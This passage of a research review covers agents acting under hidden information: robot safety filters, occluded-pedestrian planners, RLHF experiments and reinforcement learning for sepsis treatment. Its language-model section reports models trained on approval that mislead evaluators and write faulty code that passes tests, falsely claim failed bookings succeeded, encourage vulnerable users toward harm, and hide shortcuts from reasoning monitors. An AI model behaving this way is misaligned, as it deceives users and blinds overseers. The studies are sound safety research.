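Conformal prediction usually compares a model's predictions with real data, but these particles come from the robot's own model, so they cannot reveal errors in it. For example, after two silent readings, the care robot calculates a 0.5% risk of pain, and about 44 of its 8,000 particles represent a patient in pain. A filter that can ignore up to 79 particles would allow the lift, even on the ward where the alarm always misses the same patients and the true risk is 2.7%.

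Vahs and colleagues combine the filter with a controller that heads for the goal and another that gathers information about the robot's position. Only the second learns by reinforcement. They compared the complete system with partial versions and with two solvers for constrained POMDPs, in 100 runs on each of two problems. In the first problem, the robot moves along a line and gets its most accurate readings at the edge of the unsafe region. In the second, it moves on a plane and measures its distance from an antenna.

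| | Line: reached goal | Line: stayed safe | Plane: reached goal | Plane: stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 99% | 100% | 95% | 98% |
| No safety filter | 100% | 3% | 97% | 41% |
| No information gathering | 51% | 100% | 5% | 98% |
| Best constrained POMDP solver | 66% | 79% | 0% | 100% |

The complete system reached the goal safely in 99% of runs on the line and 95% on the plane, compared with 56% and 0% for the best solver. On the plane, the solvers kept the robot safe but never got it to the goal.

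The comparison somewhat favours the new system. The solvers limit expected cost, not the probability of harm, so Vahs and colleagues had to use distance to the goal as the reward and distance to the unsafe region as the cost. The solvers also have to use a single time step for everything. On the line, one solver reached the goal in 72% of runs and stayed safe in 69% with steps of one second, compared with 52% and 86% with steps of a tenth of a second. Longer steps let it plan further ahead, and shorter ones let it react sooner. The new system avoids this trade-off by running its safety filter more often than its other controllers.

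In a third problem, the robot could locate itself only by bumping into walls. With δ = 1% it would not have moved, so the experiment used δ = 10%. Over the 50 measurements in a full run, the guaranteed probability of safety is then only about 0.5%, but the robot stayed safe in 87% to 97% of runs, depending on the settings. The evidence for its safety therefore comes almost entirely from the simulation.

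### People hidden from view

Three studies from 2026 simulate hazards on roads and in crowds. All three systems plan with models their designers supplied, and none uses reinforcement learning.

*Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) simulates a car driving at 10 metres per second towards a bus-sized obstacle with a pedestrian standing behind it. The car's planner starts with a probability that somebody is there and updates it as the view changes. It then chooses movements that make progress, avoid collisions and improve the view. The table shows how often the car hit the pedestrian for each initial probability. Each column comes from 600 runs in total.

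| Pedestrian's behaviour | Initial probability 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushes out | 100% | 46.7% | 0% |
| Stops in the road | 95.8% | 30.8% | 0.8% |
| Starts slowly, then accelerates | 83.3% | 44.2% | 15.0% |
| Turns back | 56.7% | 21.7% | 7.5% |
| Hesitates | 39.2% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| All five | 75.0% | 29.3% | 5.3% |

Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero, so a planner whose prior rules out a hidden person has no reason to slow down. In the paper's example run, the car kept its speed and hit the pedestrian.

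Starting with a positive probability that a pedestrian was hidden did not always prevent a collision. In another example, the planner's estimate of that probability gradually fell to almost zero because no one had appeared. The car sped up and hit the pedestrian, who came into view after about four seconds. The simulated pedestrians wait until the car is between 10 and 25 metres away, so their absence before then is little evidence that the road is clear. Chen and colleagues correct for this by returning each imagined pedestrian to its starting position for as long as that position remains hidden.

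They also make the planner account for unlikely behaviour by having a fraction of its imagined pedestrians suddenly surge forward, reverse or freeze. With an initial probability of 0.8, raising this fraction from zero to 80% reduced collisions from 9.5% to 2.3%, but increased the time the car took to pass from 8.0 to 9.1 seconds.

Chen and colleagues also trained a reinforcement learning agent with a memory of past observations. It hit the pedestrian in 27.5% of runs. The planner did so in 5.3%, a car that always slowed down near the obstacle in 41.3%, and a car that reacted only to what it could see in 82.2%. The trained agent never hit a pedestrian who rushed out, but it drove almost the same path regardless of when the pedestrian appeared, and this path failed when pedestrians behaved differently.

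Every run contained a pedestrian, so the experiment favors high initial probabilities and does not measure how much they slow the car when no pedestrian is present. Successful runs took 6.4 seconds on average with an initial probability of zero and 8.7 seconds with 0.8. If only one bus in a thousand hid a pedestrian, a car that always assumed a probability of 0.8 would slow down unnecessarily at the other 999. Chen and colleagues suggest that a model that interprets camera images could estimate the probability for each scene, but they did not test this.

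*Beyond Fixed Goal Delivery* (Gupta, Aladum and colleagues, 2026) simulates a robot that can see people's positions but not their intentions. The small, car-like robot has to catch up with a moving person in a square 50 metres wide, where up to 200 other people are each walking to one of the four corners. For each of these people, the robot starts by giving every corner the same probability and updates the probabilities as the person moves. Every half-second, it simulates possible futures for the six nearest people and chooses its next movement.

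The study compares three planners that have the same beliefs but different options. One can change both direction and speed. The other two first choose a path, one to the target's current position and the other to its future position, and then adjust only their speed along it. With 50 people, the three performed similarly. With 200, the planner that could change direction reached the target in 98% of 500 trials, and in 97% it did so without moving within a metre of anyone. The planner that chose a path to the target's future position succeeded almost as often, in 96% of trials, but only 66% were free of such close approaches. For the planner that used the target's current position, the figures were 73% and 44%. Knowing where people were probably going was therefore much less useful to planners that could not steer around them.

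The simulated people walk straight towards their corners at a constant speed, apart from random variation, and the planner uses this same model to predict them. They do not step aside for the robot or change destination. The study does not count a close approach when the robot is standing still, even if the person would find it just as frightening.

*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) presents a planner that does not need an initial probability. The paper cites several real collisions as motivation, including one in February 2024 in which a driverless Waymo car struck a cyclist hidden behind a delivery truck. The planner tracks every position a hidden road user could occupy. It optimizes the car's route for the case in which nobody appears, but accepts a plan only if the car could still brake safely whatever emerged. If it finds no such plan, it carries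 out the braking manoeuvre it prepared in the previous step. A car that starts safe therefore always has a safe option, provided its sensors detect everything in view and its model includes every movement a hidden road user could make.

They demonstrate this with a car that approaches the crest of a hill at 14 metres per second and has a target speed of 15 metres per second. Near the crest, its view extends only 15 metres ahead, and a stationary vehicle may be beyond that. The car brakes at up to 5 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.2 seconds, so it would need 25.5 metres to stop from its target speed. To stop within 15 metres, it must slow to about 11.3 metres per second. A planner that ignored hidden vehicles could not stop in time. With a separate safety filter, the car braked hard after two seconds whether or not a vehicle was there, and it stopped just in time when there was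 one. The new planner slowed the car smoothly in advance and also stopped it in time. This is a single scenario without repeated trials, and the hidden hazard is a vehicle, not a person.

Both driving systems depend on the hazard eventually becoming visible. Slowing down gives the car time to react once the pedestrian or vehicle appears. A care robot could lift patients slowly for the same reason, but this would protect only patients who showed some sign of pain during the lift.

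### Inferring another agent's reward

An agent could also try to learn what others want and give some weight to it. Senadeera, Karimpanal and colleagues (2022), in *Sympathy-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, do this in simulations with two agents. One learns by reinforcement, while the other follows a fixed policy and stands in for a person. The learning agent never sees the other's rewards. It infers them from behaviour by inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward function that would explain the other's actions. Its own training then uses the reward

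R_symp = β · R_self + (1 − β) · L · R_other

where L puts the two sets of rewards on the same scale and β is the degree of selfishness. Earlier methods used a fixed weight, but here it depends on the situation:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−cρ))

To calculate ρ, the agent estimates the best return that it and the other could each expect after its action, and subtracts its own from the other's. It then divides by the largest absolute difference that any of its available actions would produce, so ρ lies between −1 and 1. If the designer sets c to 2, for example, β is 0.12 when the other is much worse off and 0.88 when the other is much better off. This keeps the agent from sacrificing itself, such as by letting a predator eat it, for a small benefit to somebody else.

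Senadeera and colleagues tested the method in one setting where the agents could harm each other and another where the learning agent could help the other agent. They report that the agent learned to avoid harm and to give help without doing significantly worse at its own task. They assume that some policy completes this task while also helping the other agent or avoiding harm to it, so the experiments do not cover tasks that require harm.

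The formula gives the other agent's rewards a weight of only 0.12 when that agent is much better off, so the learning agent can harm someone who is doing well with little loss to its own reward. The scaling factor L also makes the other agent's reward weights add up to the same total size as the learning agent's, so a patient who felt every touch twice as strongly as another would end up with the same weights.

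The learning agent has to observe the full state and every action of both agents. It also has to know which features of the state the other agent might care about, and the method assumes that these are the same features that affect the learning agent's own reward. Only the other agent's weights for these features are unknown. A care robot could use this method to learn how much a patient dislikes pain only if it could already see when the patient was in pain and the patient acted on that dislike. A patient too weak to pull away would behave the same during a painful lift as during a comfortable one, and the robot could conclude that the patient did not mind the pain.

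## Experiments with language models and human evaluators

Unlike a robot crossing a grid, a language model can argue for its answers, so training it on people's approval may improve its arguments more than its answers. Some experiments test this with hidden agent behaviour, such as an error that the evaluator fails to notice. Others involve a hidden human state, such as how easily a user can be influenced.

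### Wrong answers that people approve

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied hidden agent behaviour in two tasks. In one, the model was given a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program.

For the questions, the reward came from either a general reward model, trained on people's preferences between chatbot replies, or a task-specific one, trained on people's judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest of about 34 tests. This roughly imitated the human evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

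After training, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the passage, while 10 students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Questions, general reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, percentage points | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
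| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed the correctness of the model's work. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance. Lack of effort does not explain this, since those who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests.

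The trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it defended a wrong answer. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. This suggests that the misleading behavior came from the reward rather than the training algorithm.

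They also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did little better than chance on this model.

### A reward model without the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later tried to build on the question task and found serious problems with it. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the reward models never received the passage, so they could judge whether an argument sounded plausible but not whether it was true. The model in training received only the beginning of each passage, which by GPT-4o's estimate was too little to determine the answer in 86–88% of cases. When Chandna and colleagues reran the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

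They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, a newer language model (Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 2), the full passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to about 50%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance as the reward rose. Because it did not fall, they no longer count this as reward hacking. But a model that earns more reward without getting more answers right might still be learning to persuade, and they did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

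The programming result is less affected. The training setup cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Chandna and colleagues would still be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

The original authors replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong. They say they withheld the passage to imitate evaluators who don't have time to check a long text, and that many companies also cut off long inputs. They stand by their claim that the deception was unintended.

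The experiment is still informative about partial observation, because a reward model without the passage resembles an evaluator who cannot see what happened. It suggests that training on judgements made without the relevant facts can make false answers more convincing. It does not show that ordinary RLHF has this effect when the reward model has those facts, and the one corrected run suggests that it does not. The experiment is also not a clear case of a model concealing information it has, since this model usually lacked the information needed to answer.

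### Advice aimed at the users who reward it

A model usually has little information about paid evaluators, but users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied the effects of training a model on users' own thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to produce more of what had received a thumbs-up and less of what had received a thumbs-down.

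In one environment, the model tries to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. The user tends to give a bad rating when the model mentions the error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, to carry on as if it had not yet tried, or to question whether the user should travel at all. This behaviour is hidden from the user, much like that of the assistant that discards its error messages in the theory of deceptive inflation.

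The other three environments concern the user's opinions and weaknesses. In conversations about politics, the model learned to agree even with extreme views. When users asked whether to try something harmful, it left out the drawbacks and made them more likely to go ahead. The paper concedes that this environment is unrealistic because the simulated users then had a good experience and rated the model more highly.

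The most important result comes from the environment that resembles therapy. Users said they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and some rewarded the model for encouraging them. Williams and colleagues gave this group background descriptions that implied they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when the group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result did not depend on an explicit statement that a user was gullible.

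To see why 2% can be enough, suppose that vulnerable users give +1 for encouragement and −1 for sound advice, and that everyone else does the opposite.

| | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | −0.96 |
| Give everyone sound advice | 0.96 |
| Encourage only the vulnerable | 1.00 |

Giving everyone sound advice yields the most reward when a model cannot tell users apart, but a model that can identify vulnerable users gets slightly more by harming them. Inferring the hidden human state more accurately therefore makes the harm possible, because the reward is a rating rather than the user's welfare. This change in behavior is hard to detect from average ratings, which rise by only 0.04.

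All of these results come from simulated users. Williams and colleagues argue that their conclusions hold even if only a small minority of real people give feedback of this kind, which seems plausible. Chandna and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with this study, also accept that training on user feedback has caused released products to mislead people. The best-known case is ChatGPT's sycophancy incident of 2025.

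### Filters and their side effects

One of two ways Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm was to mix standard safety examples into the training data. This did little to stop the harmful advice, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests might have thought the problem was solved. The tests were also poor at detecting the harm. When 2% of the users in training were vulnerable, the scores were unchanged because nothing in the tests resembled a conversation with one of those users.

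The second method used GPT-4o-mini to read each conversation and remove the harmful ones from the training data. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked best in every environment. In the therapy environment, the filter removed most of the openly harmful conversations, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking environment, the model stopped lying about the booking and instead talked users out of making one. An outside reader would find this harder to recognize, because doubts about a trip can be sensible.

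Reading the model's reasoning was only of limited help. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model write private notes before it replied, the notes almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Training on the reasoning itself can make it even less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which a penalty that reached the model's written reasoning cut language about shortcuts by 61%. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

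That run is also the most recent evidence from training here, and it did not contribute to any released model. Williams and colleagues found the same harmful behaviour in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these models date from 2024. The corrected question task shows that a newer model may do better when it has the facts, but the task does not cover users who reward bad advice.

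Tests on people have since moved to newer models. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends work published with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, covers public policy, finance and health in the United States, Britain and India. It measures separately how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether they change what people believe and do. The distinction is useful because manipulative tactics can fail. But this kind of test examines a finished model, so it doesn't show how further training on user ratings would change the model's behavior. Harm to one participant in fifty also might not show up in an average over all participants.

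### Judging after the consequences

A user who rates advice before acting on it is really rating a prediction, and the adviser can influence that prediction. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, propose that evaluators should see a simulation of the consequences first. If the user makes choice a in a world whose true state is s, the two kinds of feedback estimate

foresight value = Σ b(s) U(s, a)

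hindsight value = Σ w(s) U(s, a)

where U is the user's utility, b is the evaluator's belief after the conversation and w is the belief of a separate simulator. A chatbot can increase the foresight value by making b more optimistic. It cannot change w if the simulator never sees the conversation, so it can increase the hindsight value only by leading the user to a better choice.

The experiments used chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and courses. In the shopping task, the chatbot could see the features of three products, and the customer had to ask about them. Buying nothing gave a utility of 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature gave −1. Buying a suitable product gave a utility equal to the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid. For example, a customer who paid $500 for a suitable television when the cheapest suitable one cost $400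 would get 0.8.

Another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and supplied the ratings for training. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while utility fell below zero. In one case, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, although neither did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and utility rose together, and the chatbot truthfully said that no television had 8K resolution.

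Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of two chatbots, both based on Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service, learned whether the product they had bought met their requirement, and then rated the service again. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
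| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were almost the same, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. On average, customers of the other chatbot would have been better off buying nothing.

This is stronger evidence than the simulations alone, because real people made the choices and felt the disappointment. But they chose among prepared questions and received prepared replies, and the outcome was a single fact that the researchers could reveal immediately. The only hidden facts were about the products, such as whether a television had 8K resolution, and the chatbot knew them while the customer did not.

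Harm to a person is harder to simulate. If a nurse rates the care robot's lifts after seeing simulated outcomes, the robot cannot learn from the ratings which silent patients are in pain unless the simulator has information about the individual patient. On the ward where patients suffer quietly, a simulator built with the old miss rate would also show too little pain. Liang and colleagues show that the AI gains nothing by distorting a separate simulator, even an inaccurate one. This removes a reason to deceive people, but the simulator's mistakes remain in the reward. They also acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over a long time.

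### Telling a reward model that the user is distressed

If the best reply depends on how a user feels, a reward model needs to take the user's state into account. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) tested how three reward models respond to this state. GPT-4o answered 127 questions about opinions and personal dilemmas without information about the user. Each reward model scored these answers with and without a description of the user, such as anxious and in need of reassurance, or ambitious and focused on action. The table gives the change in score from adding the description, in standard deviations.

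| Reward model | Distressed user | Driven user |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | +0.76 | +0.31 |
| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.02 |
| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −1.11 |

ArmoRM gave the same answer a higher score when the user was distressed, while Skywork gave it a lower one. Harry and colleagues conclude that reward models' scores vary arbitrarily with descriptions of users, and that the choice of reward model could determine whether a chatbot learns to favour or neglect vulnerable people.

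The disagreement is real, but the second conclusion goes too far. Training rewards a chatbot for choosing a better reply to a given user, not for choosing a different user. If a description of distress adds 0.76 to the score of every possible reply, the best policy stays the same. The experiment scored only one answer to each question, so it cannot show whether distress changes which answer scores highest. Skywork and DeBERTa also lowered their scores about as much for driven users as for distressed ones, so any description of the user may lower their scores.

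Harry and colleagues hold that the same answer should always get the same score, whoever the user is. They also want chatbots to adapt their answers to the user's state. These aims conflict, because a reward that trains a chatbot to reassure anxious users has to score a brusque answer lower when the user is anxious. A better test would compare two answers, one known to be better for distressed people, and check whether the reward model scores that answer higher only when the user is distressed.

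In the paper, three language models also answered the questions for each type of user. Their answers changed when the prompt described a user, but differed little between types. The models that Williams and colleagues trained distinguished sharply between types of user, so the small differences here probably result from what training rewarded, not from a limit on what models can detect.

Descriptions of real users are seldom available. Harry and colleagues estimated psychological profiles from 5,001 Reddit posts by 1,667 users, and attributed about 74% of the variation to a person's changing state and 26% to stable traits. These shares are doubtful because sampling error inflates the stable share, as Harry and colleagues acknowledge, and the effect is large with only three posts per person. Even if the scores were pure noise, the variance of people's three-post averages would be a third of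 the variance within each person, which without correction would give a stable share of 25%. The data therefore cannot separate a changing state from errors in measuring it. The test of the reward models avoids this problem because it includes an explicit description of the user's condition.

### Finding a bias that choices conceal

A chatbot could try to infer a user's hidden state from their choices. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines when those choices can reveal a bias in how the user perceives results. In the paper's setup, a user repeatedly chooses among several options, each with an unknown chance of success, and learns from experience. The AI sees the choices but not the results.

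Suppose the user correctly notices a success with probability u and mistakes a failure for a success with probability v. An option that really succeeds with probability μ then appears to succeed with probability

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

For example, suppose an exercise relieves a patient's pain on 80% of days, but the patient overlooks half of those days and never mistakes a bad day for a good one. The exercise then seems to work on 40% of days, so the patient makes the same choices as an unbiased patient whose exercise really works on 40% of days. An observer can't tell the two patients apart from any number of choices, and in the paper's simulations, programs that tried were right 50% of the time.

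Confirmation bias works differently because it depends on what the user already believes. A user who expects an option to succeed tends to see its failures as successes, and may keep choosing a poor option forever. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much reward as unbiased ones after 1,000 choices.

An AI can expose this bias by deliberately making the chosen option fail. An unbiased user soon gives up on the option, while a biased one stays with it. When the AI also dictated the choices, it needed 16 rounds to classify about 95% of users correctly, assuming both types were equally common. When users chose freely, it needed 27 rounds but imposed fewer failures on unbiased users, about 10 instead of 16. The simulated users began with a strong belief in the option being tested, which made the difference easier to see.

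The AI learns nothing from the same test about the patient who overlooks good days, because that patient perceives every failure correctly and reacts to it as anyone would. Biechy and colleagues did not test the method on people. They say that so many failures in a row would be far too disruptive in practice and that nobody should fabricate outcomes. If the option were a treatment for pain, the test would itself harm the patient.

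The impossibility result holds only when the AI sees nothing but users' choices. In the simulations, an observer who also saw the true outcomes could gradually tell biased users from unbiased ones. In the example of the patient and the exercise, this would require a record of pain that does not rely on what the patient noticed.

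## Evidence from patient records, health apps and chatbots

Intensive care units log blood pressure, laboratory results, drug doses and deaths, none of which depend on what patients notice about themselves. Researchers have used these logs to train agents that recommend treatments. Health apps and chatbots instead collect survey answers, messages and ratings. In each case, a recorded quantity is a proxy for how a person is doing. Unlike a simulation, these systems do not store the true state, so when one of them gives bad advice, it is hard to tell whether the fault lies in the reward, the data or something nobody recorded.

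### Survival as the reward for treating sepsis

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), but they disagree about how much of each to give and when. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London and elsewhere published the AI Clinician, a system that learned to recommend doses from the past cases of 17,083 patients in Boston, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. It divides each patient's stay into 4-hour blocks, assigns each block to one of 750 states and suggests doses of fluids and vasopressors.

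The reward was survival for 90 days. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defend this choice against critics who wanted more attention to short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. They cite trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse survival. They add that experienced doctors warn junior colleagues against "making the numbers look good". A reward for blood pressure would have the same weakness as a reward for a silent pain alarm, because an agent could improve the reading without helping the patient.

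Death is much harder to misread than blood pressure. But a reward based on survival arrives only once, after a long series of decisions, and ignores pain and disability among survivors. It also can't show whether a patient who died would have lived under another treatment, which we would need to know to judge counterfactual harm.

Imperial College London announced in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* that the system matched or beat the doctors' decisions 98% of the time. The figure was estimated from patient records, since no patient had received a dose on the system's advice. Komorowski and colleagues describe the system as a proof of concept that was far from ready for use on patients.

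### What the doctors knew

A patient's record shows which drugs a doctor gave, but not everything the doctor saw. If the record leaves out how sick the patient looked, aggressive treatment will seem more dangerous than it is. Statisticians call such an unrecorded factor an unmeasured confounder.

Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found a related problem when they trained agents on sepsis records with a reward for survival. The agents tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the training data included many failures of aggressive treatment and almost no examples of doing nothing. The researchers, who include three of the AI Clinician's developers, say the recommendation makes little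 clinical sense.

The reward alone does not explain this behaviour, because an agent that had seen what happens to untreated patients would presumably have learned from the same reward to treat them. In another of their experiments, the agent could decide only whether to put a patient on a breathing tube, and it chose the tube much more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognize patients who needed more care and had only one way to provide it. When the researchers also let it choose fluids and vasopressors, it no longer overused the tube, so the main fault here was that the agent had too few actions to choose from.

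A patient's record can omit important factors behind a treatment decision. Jeter and colleagues, who criticized the AI Clinician, published a chart of a patient whose blood pressure stayed very low for more than 10 hours while doctors barely raised the vasopressor dose. Komorowski and colleagues replied that this decision was very unusual and that external factors probably explain it. They may well be right, but an agent trained on the chart would observe only the low pressure, the low dose and the eventual outcome, not those factors.

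Researchers can calculate how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain a result. OVISS, a 2025 study, used data from more than 14,000 patients to train an agent to decide when to start vasopressin, a second-line vasopressor. It projected that following the agent would lower the odds of death by 19%. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide to such studies for clinicians, uses an E-value of 1.46 to show how sensitive such an estimate is to confounding. After adjustment for everything recorded, an unrecorded factor associated with both the treatment and death by a risk ratio of 1.46 would be enough to produce the whole apparent benefit. A doctor's impression of how a patient is doing could plausibly be that strong a factor.

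### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

To find out whether an agent's recommendations would save lives, researchers usually look for patients whose doctors happened to do what the agent would have done. The standard method, importance sampling, gives each patient's history H a weight

w(H) = Π π_e(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

where π_e is the agent's policy, π_b is the doctors' policy and the product runs over all the decisions in the stay. Histories that the agent's policy would make more common count for more. If the agent always recommends exactly one dose, a history in which the doctor departed from it even once has a weight of zero.

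Few patient histories match the recommended treatment at every decision. Gottesman and colleagues used a dataset of 19,275 patients with an average of 13 decisions each. If doctors chose the recommended dose half the time, independently at each decision, only 1 patient in 8,192 would match throughout, and the estimate would be based on two or three people. For the AI Clinician, Komorowski and colleagues report that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. They present this as evidence that the system avoids rare treatments, but a rate near 5% would leave very few complete matches.

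Patients whose treatment matches a policy can also be unusual. Jeter and colleagues found that a policy of never giving either drug scored better than the doctors in most of their runs. Komorowski and colleagues explain that only patients who received no drugs count towards that score, and these were the healthiest. They argue that the AI Clinician does not benefit from this bias, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This counters the charge that the system favours doing nothing, but it doesn't rule out other hidden differences between patients whose doctors agreed with the system and those whose doctors did not. Jeter and colleagues used their own model and only 5,366 patients, so their results cannot establish how well the original system performs.

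The alternative is to build a model of how patients respond and let the agent treat simulated patients. Komorowski and colleagues checked their model by simulating 2.5 million stays under the doctors' policy. It predicted a mortality of 22.47%, against an actual 22.5%. But this check tests the model only on what doctors already do, because that is where there are data.

Gottesman and colleagues show how optimistic such a model can be about a new policy. They gave +100 for survival and −100 for death, with a discount factor of 0.95 per 4-hour step. Doctors, with a mortality of 21%, scored about

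0.95¹³ × (0.79 × 100 − 0.21 × 100) = 30

If every patient survived and the average stay remained 13 steps, the score would be about 51. The study's model estimated a score of about 70 for the learned policy, which would also require the average stay to fall to about 7 steps. One form of importance sampling that drew partly on this model also favoured the agent, but a form that did not use the model showed no clear advantage.

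The recommendations were unstable. When the researchers grouped patients into 100 states and repeated the grouping from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatments. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. The reward was the same every time, so most of the recommendations depended on an arbitrary choice about how to summarize the patient.

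### Four hours at a time

Dividing hospital stays into 4-hour blocks can even make cause and effect appear reversed. Suppose a patient's blood sugar jumps at 1:00 and a nurse raises the insulin dose at 1:20. If both events fall in the same block, a common method pairs the new dose with readings from the previous block, so the jump looks like a result of the insulin. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, found this reversal in more than 70% of the cases where a glucose reading and the adjustment that followed it shared a block.

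They then tested the consequences on 30 virtual diabetes patients in a simulator that US regulators accept as a substitute for animal studies. Agents trained on 4-hour blocks did worse than the simulated clinician whose decisions they had learned from. Evaluation on the same blocks predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the agents achieved. Agents trained on the original, irregular timings beat the simulated clinician, and the predictions of their returns were fairly accurate.

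The last result shows that evaluation from past data can work under good conditions. But the simulated clinician was a reinforcement learning agent, so it presumably didn't act on bedside impressions missing from the dataset. The simulator also concerns insulin rather than sepsis, and Frost and colleagues warn that its randomly timed decisions may exaggerate the effect. Still, the AI Clinician used 4-hour blocks, as most sepsis research does.

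### Treatments that lead to dead ends

An agent may be able to learn which treatments to avoid even when the data are too thin to show which is best. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, define a dead end as a state from which the patient will die whatever anyone does next. Their reward is −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. A patient's return is therefore −1 or 0, and its expected value is minus the probability of death. The highest achievable value, Q_D(s, a), gives the lowest probability of death that is still possible after treatment a in state s. The paper divides it into three parts:

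−Q_D(s, a) = p₁ + p₂ + p₃

Here p₁ is the chance that the treatment leads to a dead end, p₂ is the chance of immediate death, and p₃ is the chance that the patient dies later despite the best possible care. The safety rule limits how often a policy π may choose the treatment:

π(s, a) ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)

For example, if the three chances are 30%, 10% and 5%, a policy may choose the treatment at most 55% of the time. If a treatment has at least an 80% chance of leading to a dead end or immediate death, the rule guarantees that the policy chooses it at most 20% of the time. The rule is not useful once the patient is in a dead end, because every treatment then has a limit of zero.

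A single set of readings shows only part of a patient's condition, so one neural network summarizes the readings and treatments so far into a state. A second network estimates Q_D. A third, trained with a reward of +1 for recovery, estimates the highest achievable probability of recovery. Since every recorded stay ends in recovery or death, the second and third networks estimate the same thing, one in terms of death and the other in terms of recovery. Comparing their estimates can catch random errors, but not a confounder missing from the records that both were trained on.

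Fatemi and colleagues trained the networks on sepsis patients from the Boston records and tested them on 282 patients who died and 2,660 who survived. The system raised a red flag when the median treatment's estimated chance of death reached 25%. About 33% of the patients who died stayed under a red flag for more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors. Twenty-four hours before death, the system flagged more than 12% of the treatments patients received, with a false positive rate of 0.6%.

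These flags clearly separate patients by risk, but a red flag does not always mean a dead end. In theory Q_D is −1 in a dead end, while the threshold for a red flag was −0.25. The threshold was lenient because, according to the paper, such networks tend to give overly optimistic estimates. Nobody survives a true dead end, but the percentages above imply that about 92 patients with long-lasting red flags died and 13 lived. The paper therefore warns doctors not to read a red flag as a mathematical dead end or use it to refuse treatment.

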